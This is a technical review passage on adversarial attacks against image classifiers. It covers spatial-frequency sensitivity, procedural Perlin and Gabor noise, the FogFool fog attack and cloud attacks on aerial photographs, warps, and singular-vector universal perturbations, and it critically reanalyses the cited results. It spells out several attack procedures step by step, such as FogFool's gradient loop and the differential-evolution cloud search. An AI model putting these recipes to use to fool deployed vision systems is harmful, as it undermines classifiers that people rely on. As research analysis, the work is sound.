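Low frequencies can also help attacks on undefended networks, including Inception v3 and the ResNet-50 that Guo and colleagues attacked. Sharma and colleagues probably got different results because their attacks searched differently. An attack that follows the network's gradient can already find harmful directions, so restricting its frequencies only removes some of them. An attack that picks directions at random, as random procedural noise does, benefits if the restriction leaves a larger share of harmful ones.

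### Fourier heat maps

In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues measured how sensitive differently trained networks are to each spatial frequency. Like Tsuzuku and Sato, they added one wave at a time, but with a fixed ℓ2 norm. They plotted the error rate for every frequency as a Fourier heat map.

On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Networks trained adversarially or on images with Gaussian noise resisted high frequencies much better but were worse at the very lowest. Yin and colleagues confirmed this pattern with filtered random noise. The ordinary network made fewer than half as many errors as the other two when the noise contained at most one cycle across the image in each direction, but far more errors when it contained only high frequencies.

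On ImageNet, the ordinary network was again sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies, although this map doesn't include waves with periods shorter than about 7 pixels. Some waves reduced accuracy to below 30% at a norm of 15.7, and to below 10% at a norm of 24. On the scale of 0 to 255, a norm of 15.7 corresponds to an amplitude of about 25 if the norm applies to each colour separately, as the formula suggests, or about 15 if it covers all three.

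Adversarial training also shifts optimised perturbations towards low frequencies. Yin and colleagues found that perturbations computed against an ordinary CIFAR-10 network were spread almost evenly over all frequencies, while those computed against an adversarially trained network were mostly at low frequencies. They warn against concluding that adversarial examples are a high-frequency problem, since the ordinary network had weaknesses at almost every frequency. Filtering out fine detail would leave many of those weaknesses in place.

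Two disturbances with the same average mix of frequencies can evidently affect a network in different ways. In one experiment, researchers trained a network on images with random noise that had the same average strength at each frequency as the fog in a standard benchmark. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy under the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%.

Heat maps are still in use. *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, a 2026 paper on networks with most of their weights removed, uses them to compare training methods on CIFAR-10. But "low" means something different in almost every study:

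| Study | Image size | "Low" frequencies | Shortest period along one axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues, filtered noise | 32 pixels | at most 1 cycle in each direction | 32 pixels |
| Guo and colleagues, best setting | 224 pixels | lowest eighth | 16 pixels |
| Sharma and colleagues, transfer tests | 299 pixels | lowest 128 of 299 | 4.7 pixels |
| *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* | 32 pixels | at most 8 cycles, both directions added | 4 pixels |

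Perlin bands 10 pixels apart would be low-frequency by the last two definitions and high-frequency by the first two.

### Fine Perlin bands and broad Gabor stripes

Co and colleagues calculated how each parameter of their random patterns correlates with the universal evasion rate:

| Noise | Parameter | Correlation with evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Gabor | wavelength λ | at least 0.52 on every network, 0.90 on the adversarially trained one |
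| Gabor | patch width σ, direction ω, isotropy ξ | at most 0.16 |
| Perlin | sine frequency φ | moderately high on the four ordinary networks |
| Perlin | number of octaves Ω | moderate and negative |
| Perlin | wavelengths λx and λy | at most 0.25 |

On ordinary networks, Perlin noise seems to work better with finer bands and Gabor noise with broader stripes. Co and colleagues take this as a sign that the two kinds of noise differ in character.

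The adversarially trained network is more susceptible to coarse patterns of both kinds, and Co and colleagues suspect that the attacks used in its training were mostly fine-grained. The heat maps support this suspicion. A perturbation that spreads evenly over all frequencies is mostly fine-grained, because three quarters of the waves in an image have a period below 4 pixels in at least one direction. Training on such perturbations would protect a network against fine bands but do little against broad ones. This explains why the correlation with the Gabor wavelength is highest on that network, but not why it is positive on the other four.

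Hard edges could be part of the answer, since they add fine waves to a coarse pattern. Variance-normalised Gabor stripes may have such edges, especially after clipping. With a budget of 16, perfectly hard-edged stripes that repeat every 60 pixels contain a 60-pixel wave of amplitude 20.4. They also contain harmonics with periods of 20, 12 and 8.6 pixels and amplitudes of 6.8, 4.1 and 2.9, respectively.

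The filter [1, 0, −1] illustrates the effect of hard edges. Its output never exceeds 3.3 on a smooth 60-pixel wave. On the hard-edged stripes it reaches 32 beside each edge, as much as on a smooth 4-pixel wave, but only at 4 positions out of 60, and it is zero at the rest. Stripes twice as broad would have half as many edges. Hard edges therefore make broad stripes affect this filter more than a smooth wave of the same width does, but no more than narrow stripes do.

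In Tsuzuku and Sato's tests with hard-edged waves, the harmonics also seem to have added little or nothing, at least for a wave in the middle frequency range. At the same budget, the main component of a hard-edged wave is about 27% stronger than a smooth wave. By interpolation, a smooth wave with that extra strength would change about 42% of predictions on GoogLeNet, 47% on ResNet-50, 57% on VGG-16 and 44% on DenseNet. The hard-edged wave changed slightly more than that on GoogLeNet, at 44.1%, and fewer on the other three.

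A more likely explanation is that the parameters are poor measures of frequency. Co and colleagues drew the Gabor wavelength from the whole range up to the side length of the image, so only about a tenth of the patterns on Inception v3 had a wavelength below 30 pixels. If those patterns were weak and all the others equally strong, the correlation would be 0.52. A positive correlation therefore doesn't have to mean that patterns keep getting stronger as their stripes get broader. On the adversarially trained network it probably does mean roughly that, since a single jump from weak to strong can't produce a correlation above 0.87.

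Some patterns are also finer than their wavelength λ implies, because the size of the Gabor patches was fixed. When λ is larger than a patch, the patch doesn't hold one full stripe, and the patch size determines the scale of the texture.

For Perlin noise, φ has a similar problem. By the printed formula, most of the patterns alias, and once they do, a higher φ no longer makes the bands finer. The negative correlation with octaves also goes against the idea that finer bands work better, because extra octaves push the bands closer together. Both Perlin correlations would make sense if a middle range of spatial frequencies worked best. Patterns with a very low φ would then be too smooth, and those with many octaves would break up into speckle.

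In the later Gabor paper, wavelengths between about 1.5 and 9 pixels changed many predictions on ordinary networks, so short wavelengths can't be weak in general. Other settings also differ between the two papers, and any of them could explain the difference in results. A more direct test would be to take the Fourier transform of each finished pattern and compare the strength of each frequency with the evasion rate.

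### Is frequency the cause of robustness?

If robust networks rely on different frequencies, a defender might try training a network to use them. Shao, Ren and colleagues tested this in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026), starting with networks that earlier researchers had trained to classify images while imitating the brain activity of people looking at photographs. These networks resist attacks better than ordinary ones, especially when they imitate the later stages of the visual system.

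To find out which frequencies each network relied on, Shao and colleagues attacked it with PGD and measured how much of the perturbation's energy fell in each band. An optimised attack with a limited budget should spend it where the network is most sensitive. Across the brain-guided networks and their controls, these shares correlated with robustness as follows:

| Cycles per image | Period on a 224-pixel image | Correlation with robustness |
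|---|---|---|
| below 3.5 | over 64 pixels | 0.87 |
| 7 to 14 | 16 to 32 pixels | −0.67 |
| 28 to 56 | 4 to 8 pixels | 0.98 |
| 56 to 112 | 2 to 4 pixels | −0.81 |

The sign of the correlation alternates across frequency bands, so it is too simple to say that robust networks use low frequencies. The band with the highest correlation is also the one people rely on most to recognise objects.

They then tried to make networks robust by changing the frequencies alone. In 30% or 50% of the training images, they left one band intact and scrambled the positions of the waves in all others. The networks came to rely more on the chosen band, but training on the band from 28 to 56 cycles made them less robust than ordinary networks, and altering 50% of the images reduced robustness more than altering 30%. Training on low frequencies improved robustness only slightly at best, even though the shift in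 reliance was much larger than in the brain-guided networks. Combining the two bands also reduced robustness.

Shao and colleagues conclude that the frequency shift is probably a by-product of learning more human-like representations rather than the main reason the brain-guided networks are robust. The shift from adversarial training could also be a side effect of other changes in the network. Their result doesn't weaken the evidence that some patterns are more harmful than others, because attackers choose a pattern's frequencies directly.

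The role of frequency also varies between images. *Natural Jammers*, from October 2026, compares a standard network with a robust one. On one group of images that the networks initially classified correctly, accuracy was still 85.1% after strong removal of high frequencies. But some of the standard network's other predictions depended entirely on high-frequency patterns. This variation might be one reason why some photographs are affected by almost every procedural noise pattern and others by hardly any, though *Natural Jammers* does not test such noise.

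*Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) comes closest to testing Gabor noise on multimodal models. It measured how sensitive two InternVL 3 models, with 2 and 8 billion parameters, were to patterns at different spatial frequencies, then added random noise from one narrow frequency band at a time. Accuracy fell most when the noise was in the band where the model was most sensitive. Gabor noise is also random and can be confined to a narrow band, so its wavelength would probably matter for these models too. How often it would fool them at a budget of 16 is unknown.

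## Smooth attacks that use fog, cloud or warping

Attackers limit a perturbation with a budget such as ε = 16 so that people won't notice it. Some drop the budget and instead make large changes that look natural, such as covering an aerial photograph with fog or warping a picture by a fraction of a pixel. An attacker can draw fog using Perlin noise without a sine colour map, so fog attacks also give some evidence on whether soft patterns mislead networks as effectively as banded ones.

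### How FogFool works

Zhuang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations*, introduced FogFool, an attack on networks that classify aerial photographs by what is on the ground. It starts with six octaves of Perlin noise, each half as high as the one before. The sum is a soft fog mask C with values between 0 and 1. The program lightens the mask and blends it with the photograph x, which is also on a scale of 0 to 1:

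F = 0.8C + 0.2

x′ = 0.6F + 0.4x = 0.4x + 0.48C + 0.12.

Where C is 0.5, two pixels with values of 100 and 200 on the scale of 0 to 255 become 132 and 172. Their difference shrinks from 100 to 40, which leaves 40% of the original contrast.

The attacker then adjusts the mask in 20 steps:

1. Use the network's gradient to calculate how raising each mask value would change the network's error.
2. Add the result to a running total from the earlier steps.
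3. Raise the mask by 1/255 where the total is positive and lower it by 1/255 where it is negative.
4. Blur the mask slightly, with a Gaussian filter whose standard deviation is 0.7 pixels.

Zhuang and colleagues tested this white-box attack on eight convolutional networks, including AlexNet, VGG16, ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B0, and on two collections of aerial photographs. UC Merced (UCM) has 2,100 pictures in 21 classes. NWPU has 30,800 in 44 classes, after the removal of the class "cloud". The average success rates, which exclude images that the network already got wrong, were:

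| Attack | UCM, any wrong class | UCM, chosen class | NWPU, any wrong class | NWPU, chosen class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FogFool | 96.79% | 97.67% | 99.96% | 99.93% |
| PGD | 99.77% | 97.99% | 99.97% | 99.79% |

FogFool is about as strong as the pixel attack PGD. Unlike random procedural noise, it can also steer the network towards a label the attacker chooses.

### The same fog without optimisation

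As a control, Zhuang and colleagues blended fog into the photographs without adjusting it to the network, and raised the share of fog from 0 to 90%. Most of the networks kept over 90% of their clean accuracy up to a share of 60%, which is what FogFool uses. Beyond that, accuracy fell sharply.

A network that keeps 90% of its accuracy under fog alone loses about one in ten of its correct predictions. With 20 steps of optimisation, the attack succeeds on nearly all the inputs the network had classified correctly, so most of the effect must come from the optimisation.

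The optimisation can change a pixel by at most 9.6 of 255 brightness levels, compared with the same fog blurred 20 times without gradient steps. Twenty steps of 1/255 move a mask value by at most 20/255, blurring can't increase that, and the blend multiplies the mask by 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. Because the photograph keeps only 40% of its contrast, the maximum change is as strong relative to the picture as 24 levels would be on a clear photograph.

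The blurring matters too. One blur multiplies a wave of spatial frequency f by exp(−2π²σ²f²), with σ = 0.7. What the attacker adds in the first step goes through 20 blurs, and what they add in the last step goes through one. If every step added the same wave to the mask with an amplitude of 1/255, the picture would end up with the following:

| Period of the wave | Share left after one blur | Final amplitude in brightness levels |
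|---|---|---|
| 2 pixels | 9% | 0.05 |
| 4 pixels | 55% | 0.6 |
| 10 pixels | 91% | 4.0 |
| 20 pixels | 98% | 7.5 |
| 60 pixels | 99.7% | 9.3 |

The blurring almost removes the finest waves. If the steps instead varied randomly from pixel to pixel but stayed the same each time, the root-mean-square change would be only about 1.3 levels. The fitted pattern is therefore faint but not especially fine-grained, and probably much weaker than the limit of 9.6.

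Results for JPEG compression suggest that this faint pattern, rather than the fog, fools the network. JPEG stores a picture as waves in blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and rounds their strengths, so it tends to delete faint detail and keep broad changes such as fog. If the broad fog had been fooling the network, JPEG should have made little difference, but at a quality setting of 50 it cut FogFool's success on ResNet-50 from 96.62% to 30.1%. PGD's success fell to 21.6%, and that of AutoAttack, a combination of several pixel attacks, fell to 28.1%. Zhuang and colleagues instead present these results as evidence that fog resists compression.

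The faint pattern most likely causes most of the errors, while the fog helps by weakening the photograph underneath. The control and the JPEG result suggest this, but Zhuang and colleagues did not test it. They could test it by subtracting the unoptimised fog picture from the optimised one and adding only the difference to the clear photograph.

Their filtering test is harder to interpret. Total variation minimisation drops half the pixels at random and fills in the picture so that neighbouring pixels differ as little as possible. After filtering, FogFool still succeeded on 68.3% of images with DenseNet-121, compared with 23.8% for PGD and 22.8% for AutoAttack. The attack may have survived the filter, as Zhuang and colleagues believe, but the filter may also have removed edges in the photograph that the fog had already weakened. They don't report how well the networks classify filtered pictures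 with unoptimised fog, which would help to distinguish these explanations.

### Transfer to other networks

To test transfer, Zhuang and colleagues fitted the fog to ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and MobileNetV2 together, then tested the images on five other networks. FogFool succeeded on average on 51.58% of UCM images and 83.74% of NWPU images. The next most successful attack was TI-FGSM, a gradient attack that blurs the gradient at each step and so also produces fairly smooth perturbations.

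| Target network | UCM, FogFool | UCM, TI-FGSM | NWPU, FogFool | NWPU, TI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 44.2% | 19.4% | 74.6% | 48.4% |
| VGG16 | 41.8% | 40.6% | 76.1% | 73.7% |
| ResNet-101 | 56.8% | 61.8% | 89.1% | 87.0% |
| DenseNet-201 | 56.5% | 62.4% | 91.3% | 87.6% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 58.6% | 68.9% | 87.5% | 84.6% |

Much of the advantage comes from AlexNet, the oldest of the five. Without it, FogFool would be 5 points behind TI-FGSM on UCM, and its lead on NWPU would shrink from 7.5 points to 2.8. Zhuang and colleagues don't state the pixel budgets of the other attacks, and giving those attacks a larger budget could have closed a gap of this size.

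The FogFool paper attributes the attack's transfer to features that different networks share. As evidence, it reports how similarly each attack shifts the inner features of the networks it was fitted to and those of the target networks, on a scale from 0 to 1. FogFool scored highest on NWPU, at 0.449 compared with 0.382 for TI-FGSM, but on UCM it was level with the best rival. Unoptimised fog might also shift every network's features in similar ways without causing many errors, so a score for it would show how much of the similarity comes from the fog itself.

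### Clouds found by search

The cloud attack in *Cloud Adversarial Example Generation for Remote Sensing Image Classification* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2024) is evidence that Perlin patterns can also mislead networks without being fitted pixel by pixel. The attacker sets only 58 numbers. A small network turns 52 of them into gradients for five Perlin grids, another five set the grids' strengths, and the last sets the cloud's thickness, from 0.1 to 0.65. At the greatest thickness, the densest spot keeps 35% of the photograph's contrast and the thinnest spot stays clear.

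This black-box attack needs the class probabilities but no gradients. It uses differential evolution, which starts with 100 random settings and improves them in rounds. For each setting, the program picks three others, a, b and c, and computes a + 0.5(b − c). For example, thicknesses of 0.30, 0.50 and 0.40 give 0.35. Each of the setting's 58 numbers then has an 80% chance of taking its new value. The program keeps the new cloud if it has a lower score, which is the probability of the true class plus a small penalty for changing the picture.

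Ma and colleagues tested eight convolutional networks on 400 UCM and 500 NWPU photographs, with up to 3,000 queries per image. Square Attack, the pixel attack in the comparison, had a budget of about 13.

| Attack | UCM, success | UCM, average queries | NWPU, success | NWPU, average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perlin clouds | 90.72% | 207 | 94.73% | 149 |
| Square Attack | 98.74% | 229 | 99.81% | 98 |

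The averages cover only successful attacks. Each round involves 100 clouds, so most successes must have come within the first few rounds. An attacker who tried a few hundred random clouds might therefore do nearly as well, but Ma and colleagues don't report that test.

Their result is compatible with the FogFool control, in which each photograph presumably got one random fog. If every cloud had an independent 10% chance of fooling the network, trying 44 clouds on each image would fool it on 99% of images. In practice, some images would need far more attempts and others fewer.

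It is less certain how smooth the clouds are. The grids have spacings of 64, 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels on a 256-pixel image. As the paper numbers them, the two finest grids get the largest weights, which would produce something closer to speckle. The example pictures look like clouds, so the paper probably has the order reversed. Its list of upper limits is also one number short.

A thick cloud can also hide the details a network needs to classify a picture. Ma and colleagues judge from examples that the objects remain largely intact, but they didn't ask people to classify the pictures. Every network they examined mostly classified cloudy baseball diamonds as golf courses. With FogFool, shrubland was mostly classified as forest. Haze would cause such mistakes if it hid the details that distinguish similar scenes, but ordinary pixel attacks on aerial photographs also tend to make networks confuse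 similar classes, so the mistakes don't show whether the haze hid those details.

FogFool may get good results on AlexNet simply because AlexNet is especially vulnerable to haze. In Ma and colleagues' tests of the cloud attack on NWPU photographs, clouds fitted to other networks fooled AlexNet 79.3% of the time on average, compared with 64.1% for the next most vulnerable network.

### Optimised fog in an older benchmark

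The fog attack of Kang and colleagues uses the diamond-square algorithm instead of Perlin noise. The algorithm starts with values at the corners of a square and sets the centre to their average plus a random offset. It does the same for the middle of each side, then repeats the process on smaller squares with smaller offsets. A white-box attacker replaces random values in this process with values calculated from the network's gradient. If the attacker adjusts the offsets at every scale, the fog also contains a faint pattern that varies from pixel to pixel.

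Adversarial training with an ℓ2 limit made networks substantially more robust to every attack that Kang and colleagues tried except fog, which suggests that the fog's broader patterns matter. If the fog had worked mainly through faint detail, this training should have helped. The heat maps of Yin and colleagues also support this, because adversarial training made their networks less robust to the very lowest frequencies. Broad patterns can thus probably mislead a network when an attacker fits them to that network and makes them strong enough, even though the random fog in the FogFool control did little.

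### Warping a picture

A warp moves the colours of a scene without changing them. In *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) give every pixel a small displacement and fill the pixel with the value found at the displaced position in the original image. When that position falls between pixels, they interpolate. For example, a pixel that takes its value from 0.3 of the way between a pixel with value 50 and a neighbour with value 100 becomes 65.

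The attacker uses gradients to find displacements that produce a chosen wrong label, with a penalty for differences between neighbouring displacements:

penalty = Σ √((Δu − Δu′)² + (Δv − Δv′)²),

where (Δu, Δv) and (Δu′, Δv′) are the displacements of two neighbouring pixels. Shifting the whole picture by the same amount costs nothing, so the penalty limits how unevenly the picture moves, not how far.

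The attack succeeded on at least 99.95% of handwritten digits from MNIST against three small networks, and on 98.84% and 99.56% of CIFAR-10 photographs against two larger ones. Xiao and colleagues also showed 93 people pairs of original and warped photographs for two seconds and asked which looked more realistic. The participants chose the warped one 47% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The viewing time was short, though, and people may notice a difference between two pictures without finding either unrealistic.

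Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson (2018), in *ADef*, developed a faster method and tested it on ImageNet. They estimate how much moving each pixel would narrow the gap between the network's scores for the correct label and a wrong one. Say the gap is 2, and moving three pixels by one pixel width each would narrow it by 3, 1 and 0. The method moves each pixel in proportion to its effect, by

gap × effect / (sum of squared effects),

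which gives 0.6, 0.2 and 0 pixels. The estimated reduction is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.2 = 2, exactly the gap. A smoothing filter makes neighbouring pixels move together, and the program repeats the calculation until the label changes, usually after about four rounds.

| Network | Success | Average largest displacement | Average largest change in pixel value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 98.94% | 0.60 pixels | 52 levels |
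| ResNet-101 | 99.78% | 0.56 pixels | 48 levels |

A warp did not count as successful if it moved any pixel by more than 3 pixels. The warps are hard to see in the examples, even though the largest change in pixel value is about three times the limit of 16 that Co and colleagues set for procedural noise.

### A warp as an added pattern

Suppose x(u) is the picture's brightness at position u. For a small displacement v,

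x(u + v) ≈ x(u) + ∇x(u) · v,

where ∇x(u) is the slope of the brightness at that position. A small warp is therefore roughly the same as adding the pattern ∇x · v to the picture.

At an edge where brightness rises by 50 levels per pixel, moving 0.3 pixels across the edge changes a pixel's value by 15. In a sky where brightness rises by half a level per pixel, the same move changes it by 0.15. Moving along an edge changes nothing, because brightness is constant in that direction. The added pattern is therefore concentrated at the picture's edges.

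The ImageNet results fit this. On Inception v3, a displacement of 0.6 pixels goes with a change of 52 levels, or about 87 levels per pixel, which implies a sharp edge. Alaifari and colleagues use the same approximation to explain why their displacements are largest at edges. Moving pixels in a flat area barely changes the image, so it has little effect on the network. Xiao and colleagues also saw the largest movements near edges. In one photograph of a mountain bike, nearly 90% of the movement was on the bike for each of the three wrong labels they targeted.

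A smooth warp adds a pattern with far more fine detail than the photograph itself, and in this respect it resembles banded noise more than fog. If the whole picture moves by the same displacement v, each wave in it contributes to the added pattern in proportion to its spatial frequency. A wave with a period of 6 pixels therefore contributes ten times as much as an equally strong wave with a period of 60. Photographs have weaker waves at high frequencies, but this only partly offsets the effect.

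If warps act like added patterns, training a network on added patterns should protect it against warps. Alaifari and colleagues tested this on MNIST. Training against PGD lowered the success rate of their warps from 99.9% to 6.7% on one network and from 99.5% to 20.4% on another. Training against warps gave no protection from PGD, which still succeeded every time. Both results make sense if warps are a small subset of all added patterns. The protection is less clear in tests by Xiao and colleagues, whose warps still fooled networks trained against PGD on 28% to 50% of digits. Their warps had no fixed limit on displacement, which might explain the difference.

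The approximation works only for small displacements. It also gives little information about how smooth the optimised warps are. *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021) reports that such attacks tend to rearrange pixels within small regions instead of bending whole shapes, whatever the weight of the smoothness penalty.

### Rotations and shifts

Rotating or shifting a whole image is the simplest kind of warp, with only an angle and two distances to choose. Even a one-degree rotation around the centre of a 299-by-299-pixel image moves the corners by 3.7 pixels, which is more than the limit in the ImageNet tests of smooth warps.

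Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, found that leading image classifiers of the time were vulnerable to rotations and shifts. Training on random rotations and shifts helped relatively little, and much less than training on the most harmful ones and combining predictions for several versions of an input.

They also found that gradient methods can't reliably find the worst rotation or shift. The gradient describes only the effect of very small moves, and a move of several pixels puts a different part of the picture at each position. An attacker has only three numbers to set, so they can search by brute force instead, without access to the network's weights.

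### Comparing noise, fog and warps

The attacks differ in how much the added pattern depends on the photograph and on the network:

| Attack | What the change looks like | Size | One change for many images? | Gradients needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banded Perlin noise | visible bands | at most 16 levels | yes | no |
| Perlin clouds | soft patches | cloud up to 65% opaque | not tested, clouds chosen per image | no, but class probabilities |
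| FogFool | soft fog and a faint fitted pattern | contrast cut to 40%, fitted part at most 9.6 levels | no, the fitted part is made for each image | yes, from the target or stand-in networks |
| Small warps | slight movement at edges | about 0.6 pixels, with changes of about 50 levels | usually made for each image | yes |
| Rotations and shifts | the whole picture turns or moves | often several pixels | usually chosen per image | no |

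*Generalizing Universal Adversarial Attacks Beyond Additive Perturbations* (2020) describes a method that optimises a single field of displacements and applies it to every image. The pattern this adds still differs between images because it depends on each image's edges. The same displacements would add nothing to a picture of a blank wall, whereas Perlin noise adds the same bands to every image, except where pixel values are clipped at black or white.

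A single soft Perlin pattern, drawn at random, seems to be a weak attack. The FogFool controls suggest this, as does the mild effect of the Perlin corruption in the benchmark by Mintun and colleagues. Neither test can be compared exactly with the banded patterns of Co and colleagues, because the strengths differ too much. Still, the bands that the sine colour map creates probably contribute more to the success of the original Perlin attack than the underlying noise does.

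## How early convolutional filters respond to coherent patterns

The first layers of a convolutional network respond to low-level features such as edges, stripes and colour blobs. Gabor noise and banded Perlin noise consist almost entirely of these features. Co and colleagues therefore suggest that procedural noise activates many low-level features at once, all over the image. The network uses these features to recognise every class, so a single pattern could disrupt the classification of almost any photograph.

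The evidence that noise patterns fool networks by acting on early convolutional filters is indirect. Filters learned from photographs often look like Gabor kernels, and the errors caused by most noise patterns were spread over many labels. For about 90% of Gabor patterns, the most common wrong label appeared on at most 9% of the images, and for about 80% of Perlin patterns, it appeared on at most 10%. A pattern that worked by resembling one kind of object would produce that object's label much more often.

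A few patterns push many of the images they fool towards one class. The strongest Gabor pattern on Inception v3 caused the network to label 37.8% of the fooled images "window screen". Another Gabor pattern was nearly as strong, but its most common label, "quilt", made up only 6.0% of the images it fooled. Perlin noise also has some bias, towards "brain coral".

Co and colleagues also suggest that Perlin noise is the stronger attack because it mixes low-level features in a more complex way. Its curved bands run in many directions, while simple Gabor stripes run in one. This difference doesn't seem to explain Perlin noise's advantage, because the number of stripe directions in Gabor noise had almost no correlation with the evasion rate.

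If the weakness lies in the early layers, transfer learning would spread it, because developers often build a new classifier by keeping the early layers of an ImageNet network unchanged and retraining only the later ones.

### A striped filter and two kinds of noise

Coherence here means that a pattern keeps the same structure over a distance. An example with an 8 × 8 pixel filter shows why this matters. Every row of the filter has the weights 1, 1, −1, −1, 1, 1, −1, −1. A grey image receives one of two perturbations, each with a budget of 16. The first is a pattern of vertical stripes, two pixels light and two pixels dark, that change the image by +16 and −16. The second changes each pixel by +16 or −16 at random. Both perturbations have the same ℓ∞ norm and the same ℓ2 norm.

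Where the stripes line up with the filter, all 64 products are +16 and the output changes by 1,024. With random pixels, about half the products are positive and half negative, so they mostly cancel, and the typical sum is 16 × √64, or 128.

As the filter slides to the right one pixel at a time, the stripes produce 1,024, 0, −1,024, 0 and then 1,024 again, in every row of the image. Later layers receive a regular pattern from the stripes and small irregular values from the random pixels:

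| Change in the filter's output | Stripes | Random pixels |
|---|---|---|
| root-mean-square size | 724 | 128 |
| average after setting negative values to zero | 256 | 51 |
| share of positions above 300 | 25% | 1% |
| typical sum over 16 separate windows, where the stripes line up | 16,384 | 512 |

In the last row, a later layer adds up outputs from a larger area. The stripes' contributions keep adding while the random ones keep cancelling, so the ratio grows from 8 to 32. If the network first sets negative outputs to zero, the random contributions no longer cancel fully, but the ratio is still about 20.

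Faint stripes can also change this filter's output as much as a stronger edge in the photograph. A single vertical edge needs a brightness difference of 64 levels to change the output by 1,024. The stripes differ by only 32 levels between light and dark, but they produce the same change at a quarter of all positions.

A single filter's largest output for a coherent pattern is at most √n times its typical output for a random one, where n is the number of weights in the filter. The first filters in VGG-19 cover 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, so their limit is about 5. Those in ResNet-50 cover 7 × 7 pixels in three colours, so their limit is about 12.

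The stripes have to match the filter. Horizontal stripes, or vertical stripes twice as wide, produce an output of zero at every position, which is less than random pixels produce. But a network has many filters, so stripes that don't match one may match another. Tsuzuku and Sato use a Fourier argument to cover this more generally for waves.

Coherence doesn't increase the total response either. A full set of 64 mutually orthogonal filters of this size, with weights of 1 and −1, would give the same sum of squared outputs for both perturbations. In the aligned position, one filter produces the stripes' entire sum, 1,024², whereas with random pixels each of the 64 filters contributes about 128². Concentration helps the attacker only if the network responds differently to one large output than to many small ones, or if its learned filters cover stripes better than random detail. Both are plausible.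 For example, a threshold of 300 removes nearly all the random outputs in the table but leaves the peaks of the striped ones.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) describes a similar effect among features in hidden layers. A layer can represent more features than it has dimensions if few are active at once. The features then overlap, and each one slightly activates others. Learned negative biases can suppress these false activations, but only while their total is small enough. An attacker can choose a perturbation that makes the false activations add up. Whether procedural noise also does this is unknown.

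### The singular vector attack

Optimised perturbations give some evidence about which patterns disturb early layers. In *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017) computed patterns that change the output of one chosen hidden layer as much as possible. These patterns look more like procedural noise than the other optimised perturbations that Co and colleagues considered.

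The method uses the layer's Jacobian J(x), a table with a row for each hidden value and a column for each pixel value of the image x. Each entry gives the rate at which that hidden value rises with that pixel value. If f(x) stands for all the values in the layer and s is a small perturbation, then

f(x + s) − f(x) ≈ J(x)s.

The attacker wants one s that produces large changes on many images, and therefore maximises

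Σⱼ Σₖ |(J(xⱼ)s)ₖ|^q, with a largest pixel change of 10,

where j runs over the images and k over the hidden values. Khrulkov and Oseledets mostly used q = 10, which gives the largest changes far more weight than the rest.

For 64 images and the first pooling layer of VGG-19, the full table would take up about 30 terabytes. The power method avoids writing it out, because it needs only the products of the table with a vector:

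1. Start with any pattern s and calculate the changes Js.
2. Raise each change to the power q − 1, keeping its sign.
3. Multiply the result by the transposed table. This shows, for each pixel value, whether raising it would increase the total.
4. Set the pixel value to 1 if it would and to −1 if it wouldn't, then repeat from the first step.

For example, suppose there are three pixels and two hidden values, the table's rows are (3, −2, 1) and (1, −1, 2), and q = 2. The pattern (1, 1, 1) changes the hidden values by 2 and 2. The third step gives 8, −6 and 6, so the new pattern is (1, −1, 1), which changes the hidden values by 6 and 4. This raises the sum of squares from 8 to 52, and another round leaves the pattern unchanged.

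Finally, the attacker multiplies the pattern by 10. Because of the fourth step, almost every pixel value changes by the full budget, so the pattern has hard edges, like strongly clipped procedural noise.

Khrulkov and Oseledets used 64 images to compute each pattern and tested it on 50,000. The share of changed labels depended on the layer they had targeted:

| Targeted layer | VGG-16 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|
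| end of block 2 | 52% | 60% |
| block 3, first convolution | 39% | 33% |
| block 3, second convolution | 50% | 50% |
| block 3, third convolution | 50% | 52% |

On ResNet-50, targeting the first convolution changed 44% of labels, and targeting three other layers changed 34% or 35%.

The earliest layer listed gave the best pattern for each network, which supports the low-level hypothesis. But the rate doesn't fall steadily with depth: the third convolution in block 3 does better than the first. "Early" is also a loose term here. Block 2 of VGG-19 ends after four convolutional layers, where each value depends on an area of 16 × 16 pixels, enough for a small piece of texture. One of the weaker ResNet-50 layers also seems, from its name, to be in the second of the network's five stages.

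Computing the patterns takes very few images. With 16 images, the fooling rate on VGG-19 was 56%, and with q = 5 it levelled off at about 63%. The earlier method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues needs about 3,000 images to reach 60%.

The patterns also transfer well between networks. The best VGG-19 pattern changed 60% of labels on VGG-16 and 47% on ResNet-50, while those networks' own best patterns changed 52% and 44%. Khrulkov and Oseledets think this may be because different networks learn to detect edges, so a pattern full of edges disturbs them all.

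### What a visual resemblance can prove

The patterns that the attack produces for early layers look like Gabor and Perlin noise. They also resemble images that other researchers computed to excite edge-detecting neurons in GoogLeNet. Since the attack maximises the disturbance in a layer, some procedural patterns that look similar probably disturb early layers too.

Visual similarity can't establish how much Perlin patterns disturb early filters. Stripes four and eight pixels apart look fairly alike, but the filter in the example responds strongly to one and not at all to the other. A better test would be to calculate Js for many Perlin patterns and compare the size of the changes with those from random pixels and from the singular vector attack.

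A large disturbance in an early layer doesn't have to cause a wrong label. On VGG-19, the pattern for the third convolution in block 3 had a singular value (the maximised size of the change) of 3,064, compared with 785 for the pattern at the end of block 2, but it changed fewer labels than the block 2 pattern. The two layers may use different scales, so the singular values aren't strictly comparable. Khrulkov and Oseledets note that a higher singular value doesn't necessarily mean a higher fooling rate.

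Even calling a filter an "edge detector" may be an overstatement. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of interpretability research, notes that single neurons often encode several unrelated concepts. It also warns that an explanation may describe a story people have imposed on the network rather than what the network actually computes.

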